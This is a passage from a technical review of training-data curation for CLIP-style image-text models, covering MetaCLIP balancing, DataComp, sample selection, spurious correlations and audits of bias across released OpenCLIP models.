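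This rule can create a correlation between style and class. Suppose 1% of dog captions and 1% of okapi captions contain the word "sketch", and the captions match no other entry on the list. MetaCLIP keeps about 10,100 of the 20,000 sketched dogs but only 19,800 of the other 1,980,000 dogs. About a third of the remaining dogs are sketches, while sketches still make up 1% of the okapis.

The example also shows that the cap is soft, because 29,900 dogs remain. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 of the 54 million captions containing "photo" survive, but their rule must keep more than that if many of those captions also name rarer concepts. They did not measure the link between style and class, but it would probably be weaker in real captions than in this example, since real captions match other words too and often don't name the style.

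### How much balancing helps

Xu and colleagues selected 400 million pairs and trained CLIP with OpenAI's settings. The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in per cent for models trained on three datasets of about this size.

| Image encoder | OpenAI's pairs | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

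MetaCLIP also scored about 1.5 points higher than OpenAI's models on average over 26 tasks. The cap can't explain this difference, because OpenAI also used a cap of 20,000. The two datasets come from different web sources, and Xu and colleagues had to guess some of OpenAI's choices.

Within MetaCLIP's own pool, balancing raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 60.8% to 65.5%, with 400 million matched pairs and the same amount of training in both cases. Caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave almost the same accuracy as a cap of 20,000.

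Even this gain may not come entirely from concept frequencies. Human raters scored 100 random pairs each from the balanced and unbalanced data on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score for how well the caption matched the image was 4.41 with balancing and 3.72 without. Capping a word like "photo" removes many uninformative captions, such as "untitled photo", so balancing improves the captions as well as changing the mix of concepts.

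Balancing also made the model worse at some tasks. Compared with a model trained on the whole unbalanced pool, the model trained on balanced data was more accurate on bird species (63.4% against 50.8%) but less accurate on car models (70.7% against 77.0%).

### Balancing many languages

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages. Each language has its own concept list because the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" is a common word in German and also the name of an American university.

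Each language also has its own cap. In the original MetaCLIP data, concepts below the cap account for 6% of all matches, and Chuang and colleagues set each language's cap to keep that share the same. A single cap would leave languages with less data unbalanced. For example, if a language's most common concept has 100,000 matches, a cap of 170,000 removes nothing. A ViT-B/32 scored 64.7% on the English ImageNet test with separate caps and 61.1% with a single cap, but one trained only on English pairs scored 67.5%.

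Adding languages within a fixed training budget reduces the number of English pairs used for training. A larger encoder, ViT-H/14, scored 80.4% on ImageNet after training on 13 billion English pairs, but 79.5% after 13 billion pairs from all languages. English made up 44% of the multilingual data, so Chuang and colleagues increased training to 29 billion pairs to restore the amount of English, and accuracy rose to 81.3%. On a test of landmarks from around the world, switching from English to multilingual data raised accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8%, with 13 billion pairs in both runs.

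MetaCLIP counts words in captions, which may not mention everything in the picture. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) therefore combines caption balancing with sampling from clusters of similar images. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses a trained encoder to match each image to its nearest concepts, then samples images in inverse proportion to how common those concepts are. The resulting balanced set contains 85 million images.

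### Unique pairs and pairs seen

A budget can limit the number of different pairs in a dataset or the number of pairs a model sees in training, counting repeats. *DataComp* limits the number seen in training. LAION's *Announcing DataComp* describes a competition in which participants propose training sets while the training code, settings and compute stay fixed. The organizers supply a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, or a smaller pool for less compute, and participants test their own models on 38 test sets.

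At one of these scales, the pool has 1.28 billion pairs, and the model trains on the same number, counting repeats. A participant who keeps the whole pool trains on each pair once, and one who keeps a tenth of it trains on each pair ten times. The result therefore reflects both the benefit of better pairs and the harm from repeating them. This harm explains why a strict filter can do better than a looser one in a short training run but worse in a long one, as in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*.

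The table sorts the comparisons above by what they hold constant. Where two values appear, they are in the order of the first column.

| Comparison | Unique pairs | Pairs seen | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, unbalanced and balanced | 400M each | 12.8B each | 60.8, 65.5 |
| MetaCLIP, whole pool and balanced | 1.6B, 400M | 12.8B each | 61.9, 65.5 |
| MetaCLIP 2, English and all languages | More with all languages | 13B each | 80.4, 79.5 |
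| MetaCLIP 2, English and all languages, longer training | More with all languages | 13B, 29B | 80.4, 81.3 |

Only the MetaCLIP comparison between two sets of 400 million pairs holds both numbers constant. In the unbalanced runs, repetition mattered little at this scale, since seeing 1.6 billion pairs eight times each gave only 1.1 points more than seeing 400 million pairs 32 times each.

### Partial balancing with changing samples

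Liang and colleagues argue against making concepts equally common. Their method, DynamiCS (dynamic cluster-based sampling), groups similar images into clusters and sets the number of samples from cluster i to

Sᵢ = T × cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

Here cᵢ is the cluster's original size and T is the total number of samples. With α = 1 the clusters keep their natural proportions, and with α = 0 they all contribute equally. For clusters of 1,000,000 and 1,000 images, α = 0.2 reduces the ratio from 1,000:1 to about 4:1. If a small cluster has too few images to fill its share, the method repeats some of them.

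In a short training run, α = 0.2 gave 39.2% on ImageNet and α = 0 gave 38.5%. The 0.7-point difference is weak evidence against full equality. MetaCLIP does not fully equalize concepts either, because those below the cap keep their natural differences. The methods differ more clearly in that MetaCLIP never repeats rare pairs to make them more common.

DynamiCS also draws a new sample for each pass through the data. Liang and colleagues tested this resampling separately on about 130 million filtered DataComp pairs. Every training run processed the same number of pairs, and each pass used half of the dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on Let It Wag!, Udandarao and colleagues' test of rare concepts.

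| Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Random half, fixed | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Random half, redrawn for each pass | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| Balanced clusters, fixed | 68.0 | 43.7 |
| Balanced clusters, redrawn for each pass | 69.2 | 46.5 |

Redrawing the sample added 1.2 to 1.7 points on ImageNet, because the model saw more unique pairs. Balancing added 3.0 to 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8 to 10 points on rare concepts. Comparing the full method with a fixed random half would have made both gains look like the result of balancing.

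Compared with fixed random sampling, DynamiCS raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%. MetaCLIP also improved on birds and got worse on cars. Cars may be so common on the web that balancing removes many useful pictures of them.

### Scoring individual pairs

Capping and cluster sampling choose at random among pairs with the same concepts. Other methods rank individual pairs, often by the CLIP score that LAION's filter uses. In *INFCLIP*, Ki and Chung (2026) trained models on each tenth of a dataset sorted by this score, and the highest-scoring tenth was not the best training data. Pairs with very high scores are often simple or redundant.

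The InfCLIP score estimates how much a pair contributes to a target task. Removing the tenth of Conceptual Captions 3M with the highest InfCLIP scores lowered ImageNet accuracy from 16.4% to 9.2%, while removing a random tenth lowered it only to 15.0%. High-scoring pairs tend to show things related to ImageNet's classes, so part of the drop to 9.2% may come from having fewer examples of those classes.

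Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, score images by how much they add to rare visual features. The features, such as an object, a texture or part of the background, come from a sparse autoencoder. The method then builds a subset S that maximizes

F(S) = Σ_c log( 1 + Σᵢ xᵢ(c) ), with i running over the images in S

where xᵢ(c) is the strength of feature c in image i. If a feature has strength 1 in every image that contains it, the first such image adds log 2 = 0.69 to the total, and the hundredth adds only 0.01. The method also gives an image credit for features of similar images, so that it doesn't favour isolated oddities.

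Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 encoder on subsets of Conceptual Captions 12M. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Selection | 10% of pairs | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| Highest CLIP scores | 3.2 | 15.2 | 23.9 |
| Rare visual features | 6.4 | 16.6 | 25.9 |

The full dataset gave 32.4%, so the method reduced the loss from discarding data but did not eliminate it. Choosing images only for their rarity worked badly. On a test of North American bird species, classifiers trained on 10% of the images reached 42.9% with the full method, 35.6% with random selection and 33.1% with selection by rarity alone.

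The bird dataset also shows how such selection might weaken a spurious correlation. Of its 23,929 training images, 160 contain a person's hand. Random selection kept 20 of these, covering 20 species, while Zhang and colleagues' method kept 60, covering 50 species. On test images with a prominent hand, accuracy was 28.6% after random selection and 51.4% with their method. When more species appear near hands, a hand is less useful as evidence for any one of them.

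*Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images without captions, also found that choosing among images of the same class can matter more than balancing classes. Its method improved the trained models while leaving most class proportions roughly unchanged.

### When balanced classes keep the shortcut

As with drawing styles, balancing the classes does not remove a link between class and background. Suppose a dataset has 3,600 landbirds and 1,200 waterbirds, and 95% of each appear on their usual background. The table shows the effect of discarding landbirds until the classes are equal, or discarding images until all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The last column gives the accuracy, on each dataset, of a rule that predicts the class from the background alone.

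| Dataset | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,420 | 180 | 60 | 1,140 | 95% |
| Equal classes | 1,140 | 60 | 60 | 1,140 | 95% |
| Equal combinations | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% |

In the dataset with equal classes, the two backgrounds are also equally common, with 1,200 images each. A MetaCLIP-style cap on the words "landbird", "waterbird", "land" and "water" would therefore have no imbalance to correct. Making all combinations of bird and background equally common removes the link between them, but leaves only 240 of the 4,800 images and requires a background label for every image.

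In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether selection can help without such labels. A coreset is a small subset meant to train a model nearly as well as the full dataset. They compared selection methods on ten datasets with known spurious correlations, balancing the classes as far as possible and keeping the number of training steps constant. They measured the strength of a correlation by the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a) in a dataset.

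One of the datasets was Waterbirds, in which 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. The ratio in a random tenth of Waterbirds was 1.87, close to the 1.90 (0.95 / 0.50) in the invented dataset with equal classes.

Selecting images that were difficult for a preliminary classifier usually weakened the correlation, because a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes on unusual combinations of class and background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after training on 40% of the images from four of the datasets. "Equal combinations" uses the background or attribute labels, which the other methods lack.

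| Dataset | Random | Most difficult | Easiest | Equal combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| UrbanCars, co-occurring objects | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.6 |
| MetaShift, backgrounds | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| CelebA, hair | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Choosing the most difficult examples was better than random selection on six of the ten datasets, equal on one and worse on three. Difficult images include mislabelled and very unusual ones as well as those that contradict a shortcut. In very small subsets, choosing the most difficult examples often led to poor worst-group accuracy even though it produced the weakest correlations.

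Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of a subset's composition from the effect of which images it contains, using 10% of the Waterbirds images. Their method raised the share of birds on unusual backgrounds to 18.8%, from 4.0% in a random subset, and raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 68.6%. Images chosen at random, but with the same number for each combination of bird and background as in their subset, gave 63.7%. Composition explains about 11 of the 16 points, and the rest depends on which images represent each combination. With the same composition but the most difficult images, worst-group accuracy was only 52.2%. Training on all the images gave 80.1%, higher than any of these subsets.

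These tests used ordinary classifiers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, so they may not predict how selection affects CLIP. Several of the selection studies report CLIP's average accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, shown here in per cent.

| Training data | ImageNet | Shifted test sets | Shifted / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pairs, ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 61.6 | 0.82 |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 61.3 | 0.80 |
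| LAION-400M, random sample, ViT-B/16 | 59.8 | 47.4 | 0.79 |
| LAION-400M, DynamiCS, ViT-B/16 | 65.0 | 52.0 | 0.80 |

DynamiCS made CLIP more accurate on both kinds of test, but the ratio barely changed. T-MARS, which masks printed text before scoring, had a similar result. These results suggest that selection mainly raises accuracy, although the average can hide changes in opposite directions. For example, the MetaCLIP model scored 5.4 points higher than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.3 points lower on ImageNet-A. The gain on sketches may mean only that MetaCLIP's data contains more drawings.

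In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) tried to weaken a different shortcut, the traces that image generators leave in synthetic pictures. They kept the number of training images at 500,000 but used up to four generators for each caption, which left as few as 125,000 captions. The full method outperformed an earlier single-generator method by 19.0% on a combined measure of several tasks. It also changed the training loss and added deliberately misleading captions, so the gain does not isolate the effect of mixing generators. As with camera traces, mixing generators can weaken a shortcut only if the generators' traces vary with the subject of the picture.

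Removing near-duplicate images can also change how often different groups of people appear in particular roles. Suppose a dataset has 100 very similar photographs of doctors, 80 of men and 20 of women, and a deduplication method keeps ten. Even if it chooses at random, there is about a 10% chance that no women remain. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) modifies an existing method, SemDeDup, to take account of under-represented groups when choosing which similar images to keep. CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M deduplicated in this way had better fairness scores on two datasets of people, FairFace and FACET, than models trained with SemDeDup, and their ordinary zero-shot accuracy was about the same.

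## Comparing 194 released models

The selection studies each trained a few models on datasets that differed in a known way. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) instead compared 194 models that other developers had already released through OpenCLIP. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets contain 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The largest datasets are far bigger than the 15 million pairs used in the mixing experiments, but nobody chose them to isolate a cause.

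### Worst-group accuracy and the two tests

Sarridis and colleagues measured resistance to spurious correlations by worst-group accuracy, where each combination of class and spurious feature is a group.

One of their tests uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model classifies each person's hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 images.

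| Group | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 130 | 92% |
| Other women | 450 | 90% |
| Blond men | 10 | 60% |
| Other men | 410 | 95% |

The overall accuracy is 92%, but the worst-group accuracy is 60%. Blond men are the rarest group in the real CelebA too, and usually the group with the lowest accuracy.

The other test, UrbanCars, has two spurious features. Each image shows a car and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, pasted onto a background. The model must tell city cars (compacts, sports cars and sedans) from country cars (trucks, jeeps and pickups), while the background and the second object each suggest city or country. Combining car type, background and object gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. A pickup on a city street beside a traffic light is a hard case because both features suggest the wrong class.

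All the models classified the images zero-shot, so a preference for "blond" in pictures of women would have to come from their web training data. Sarridis and colleagues did not count such associations in any of the 24 datasets.

### Model size and data size

The table gives rank correlations across the models.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
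|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models usually do better on ImageNet, but model size has almost no relationship with the UrbanCars score. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of that score, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

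Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make more use of context. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between data size and accuracy was 0.53 when both matched and 0.54 when both conflicted.

A worst-group score can also be low because the model leans towards one class in every picture, which the wording of the prompts can cause. With two classes, random guessing is right half the time, so a score of 31.2% means the model usually picks the wrong class in some group. Either reliance on the background or a lean towards one class could explain this. Suppose the car adds 2 points of evidence for the right class, a misleading background and object each subtract 0.5, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The worst group's accuracy is then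 Φ(1) = 84%. If the model also leans towards "city" by 0.8 points, accuracy on country cars with misleading surroundings falls to Φ(0.2) = 58%, although the background and object have the same effect as before.

The wording of the prompts affected the result. When Sarridis and colleagues used ImageNet's 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the one for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Data size still had the stronger correlation.

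### Matched comparisons of model size

Larger models often have newer designs and better data, so a correlation across all 194 models mixes the effects of size, design and data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore formed 11 matched groups. The models in each group share a model family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size, but differ in encoder size. The table gives worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, in per cent, for five of the groups. The encoder sizes, in ascending order, are base (B), large (L), huge (H), giant (g) and bigG. CLIPA is a way of training CLIP with less compute, and WebLI is Google's collection of 10 billion multilingual image-text pairs.

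| Model family and data | Encoder sizes | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp, 224 pixels | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2, 378 pixels | H, bigG | 76.8, 31.2 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI, 384 pixels | B, L, g | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |

Sarridis and colleagues compared every smaller model with every larger one in its group, which gives 26 pairs. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, and its average lead across all 26 was 2.6 points. On average, it was 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars.

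The average loss on UrbanCars comes mostly from the nine pairs trained on WebLI, in which the larger model lost 14.9 points on average. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model gained an average of 1.5 points. All five WebLI groups include a step from a base to a large encoder, where the average loss was 29.8 points, and no other group includes that step. The loss may therefore come from the WebLI models or from that change of size. Only 12 of the 26 pairs improved and 13 got worse, so the matched groups are better evidence that larger encoders don't reliably help than that they do harm.

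Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The UrbanCars scores of the models named individually in the paper are all multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 test images per group. With that many images, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 4.4 points, about as large as the average loss. On CounterAnimal, by contrast, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger encoders and better data both reduced the drop in accuracy.

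### What the matching leaves out

Unlike a fixed-size training experiment, a matched group holds constant only the properties used for matching. These do not include the number of pairs processed in training. According to the model names in OpenCLIP's list, the large and huge LAION-2B models processed 32 billion pairs, two giant ones processed 12 billion and 34 billion, and the bigG model processed 39 billion.

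One of the audit's comparisons of patch size shows how this can mislead. Larger patches lowered ImageNet accuracy in six of seven matched groups, but raised it by 4.5 points in the DataComp group. OpenCLIP lists two ViT-B/16 models trained on DataComp selections, one of which processed 13 billion pairs during training and the other about one billion. *DataComp* reports that the second reached only 63.1% on ImageNet. Averaging the two would lower the score for small patches and could explain why larger patches did better in this group.

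There are also fewer than 194 independent models. OpenCLIP lists some weight files twice, under names that differ only in the activation function. For example, an earlier release of the list has four entries for YFCC-15M but only two different files. Sarridis and colleagues seem to have counted both names, because they report averages only for datasets with at least three models, and they include YFCC-15M.

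Several averages therefore rest on very few configurations. The row for MetaCLIP's 5.4-billion-pair dataset is identical to the row for one model family, Meta's Perception Encoder, so the effects of data and architecture can't be separated there. The same release of the list has three encoders trained on MetaCLIP's 400-million-pair dataset. The two smaller ones scored 71.2% and 54.4% on UrbanCars, and the dataset's average was 47.5%. If the three count equally, the largest scored only about 17%.

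### The 25-point gain from curation

Sarridis and colleagues claim that data curation can raise worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap to curation.

But CommonCrawl-2.5B appears to be a curated dataset. The only weights in OpenCLIP's list trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs are in files labelled "metaclip" and "fullcc2.5b", and OpenCLIP's *list pretrained* page describes them as MetaCLIP weights. MetaCLIP's developers made this dataset with their usual method, capping 10.7 billion matching pairs at 170,000 per concept. The accuracies also fit, as all five encoder types score within two points of MetaCLIP's published ImageNet results for this dataset.

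DFNDR-2B differs from the MetaCLIP data in more than the choice of pairs. A trained data filtering network (DFN) selects its pairs, and the dataset also includes synthetic captions and the outputs of teacher models for the new model to imitate. The architectures differ too. The DFNDR-2B averages are nearly equal to those of MobileCLIP2, a family of efficient models, while the MetaCLIP weights belong to standard vision transformers. Models trained on DFN-2B, which uses the same kind of filter without the teachers, averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars. About 16 points of the 25-point gap are therefore between DFN-2B and DFNDR-2B, which have similar filtering.

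The paper's comparison of patch sizes allows a closer test because it includes scores for the same encoders trained on different datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent and lists CommonCrawl-2.5B under its more accurate name.

| Training data | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pairs | 51.2 | 29.6 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
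| LAION-400M | 66.4 | 52.0 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| MetaCLIP, 400M pairs | 71.2 | 54.4 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| LAION-2B | 67.2 | 66.0 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5B pairs | 70.8 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

With the same encoder and roughly the same dataset size, MetaCLIP's balanced data beat LAION's CLIP-filtered data by 2 to 5 points on UrbanCars but trailed it by 4 to 12 points on CelebA. MetaCLIP's developers blurred the faces in their training images, which may explain the CelebA result, although *DataComp* reports that blurring faces in its own images had little effect on performance.

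Models trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs scored 20 and 25 points higher on UrbanCars than those trained on OpenAI's pairs, although both datasets are curated. MetaCLIP reconstructs OpenAI's selection procedure and uses the same cap and training settings, but the web sources and some details of the selection differ. The size of this gap is a reason for caution in crediting large differences to curation.

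### CommonPool and DataComp

CommonPool is the DataComp competition's pool of web pairs. The audit describes CommonPool-1B as unfiltered and DataComp-1B as filtered, and both average 62.0% on UrbanCars. The equal averages don't show that filtering has no effect, because the models behind them are too different, even though this comparison looks like a fairer test of filtering.

OpenCLIP lists six CommonPool models at this scale, all with a ViT-B/16 encoder. One was trained on the whole pool of 1.28 billion pairs and the other five on filtered parts of it. Their ImageNet accuracies in *DataComp* range from 45.9% to 57.8% and average 54.0%, the same as the audit's figure for CommonPool-1B. Most of the models in the "unfiltered" row were therefore trained on filtered data.

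Most models in the DataComp-1B row have other architectures. The earlier release of OpenCLIP's list contains 15 ViTamin models, which combine convolutional layers with a transformer, six CLIPA models and a handful of standard vision transformers. Many have larger encoders than the CommonPool models. The DataComp-1B models average 77.3% on ImageNet, 23 points more than the CommonPool models, but do no better on UrbanCars.

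The six CommonPool models are close to a controlled experiment because they differ mainly in how their training data was filtered. They have the same encoder and pool, and each saw 1.28 billion pairs in training. Their UrbanCars scores have a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Sarridis and colleagues report only this spread and the average, but the six separate scores would show which filters helped. Even with those scores, it would be hard to separate the effect of filtering from that of repetition, because a stricter filter leaves fewer pairs and the model sees each one more often.

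### More data or very little data

Data size still had a correlation of 0.41 with the UrbanCars score, and Sarridis and colleagues call training data the most reliable way to improve robustness. Much of that correlation seems to come from very small datasets. CommonPool models averaged 21.2% when the pool had 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with 1.28 billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Training length also grew with the pool, and the encoder changed twice across these scales. Models at the smallest scale averaged only 3.8% on ImageNet, so their failures on UrbanCars may reflect weak recognition more than reliance on shortcuts.

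Among the 13 datasets of about 900 million pairs or more in the paper's table, the rank correlation between size and average UrbanCars score is close to zero. Averaging by dataset hides differences between models, but the averages show no benefit from collecting more pairs once a dataset is this large.

The MetaCLIP models allow a cleaner comparison, because all of them saw 12.8 billion pairs in training, counting repeats. Going from 400 million to 2.5 billion unique pairs raised the UrbanCars score of the ViT-B/32 by 14.8 points but lowered that of the ViT-B/16 by 0.4. The benefit of more data may depend on how finely the encoder divides the image, but the difference may also be chance, since there is only one model of each kind.

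### Social associations in 131 CLIP models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of association in an earlier audit, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They tested whether 131 CLIP models place some groups closer than others to pleasant words and images. The models covered 26 training datasets and 55 architectures.

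Let s(w) be an item's average similarity to pleasant examples minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. For two groups of items, X and Y, the effect size is

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over both groups

Suppose s averages 0.06 for pictures of flowers and −0.02 for pictures of insects, and its standard deviation over all the pictures is 0.05. Then d = 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, a strong association of flowers with pleasantness. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on each model, using images, text or both, and obtained 3,406 effect sizes. A positive d means that the model shares an association documented in people.

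| Comparison | Average d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women and men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young and old people | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Ghate and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts d from dataset family, architecture, parameter count and dataset size. Only dataset family had a significant effect. Compared with Conceptual Captions 12M, d was higher by 0.61 for DFN data, 0.40 for CommonPool, 0.36 for DataComp, 0.33 for LAION and 0.31 for MetaCLIP. They chose Conceptual Captions 12M as the baseline because its creators had replaced people's names with a general token, which they expected to reduce bias.

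These coefficients are hard to interpret. The earlier release of OpenCLIP's list has only one weight file trained on Conceptual Captions 12M, a ResNet-50, so the baseline may be a single small model. The regression also gives each dataset family one coefficient for all 26 tests, eight of which concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. On those eight, models that performed better on ordinary tasks had higher d, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82. DFN's coefficient may therefore be high partly because its models have learned what people think of flowers and weapons, which isn't a social bias.

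Measurements of social bias can also depend on incidental features of the test images. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) found that small changes unrelated to gender, such as shifting the colours or masking an object, altered models' predictions and obscured the gender bias being measured.

In both audits, a model's size is a poor guide to its biases, and the choice of training data matters more. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, 2025) likewise identifies the source of the data as the key determinant of social bias. An earlier version, *Scaling for Fairness?* (2025), reports that larger datasets can reduce some biases and amplify others when their composition is unbalanced. All of this work treats a dataset mostly as a single unit and never counts how often classes or groups of people appear with particular features, so it can't show whether class distribution shift explains the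 differences.

In their audits, Sarridis and colleagues found that the amount of data predicted worst-group accuracy, but Ghate and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on social associations. The regression by Ghate and colleagues had limited power to detect such an effect, because many dataset families come in only one or two sizes.

The two studies also rank DFN data differently. It gave the strongest associations in Ghate and colleagues' regression, but in the later audit, the models trained on DFN-5B had the best average on CelebA (86.2%) and one of the best on UrbanCars (77.0%). Both results can be true, because a filter that favours pairs whose image and caption clearly match could help a model recognize hair or a car in unusual surroundings and still keep captions that describe some groups of people more favourably than others.
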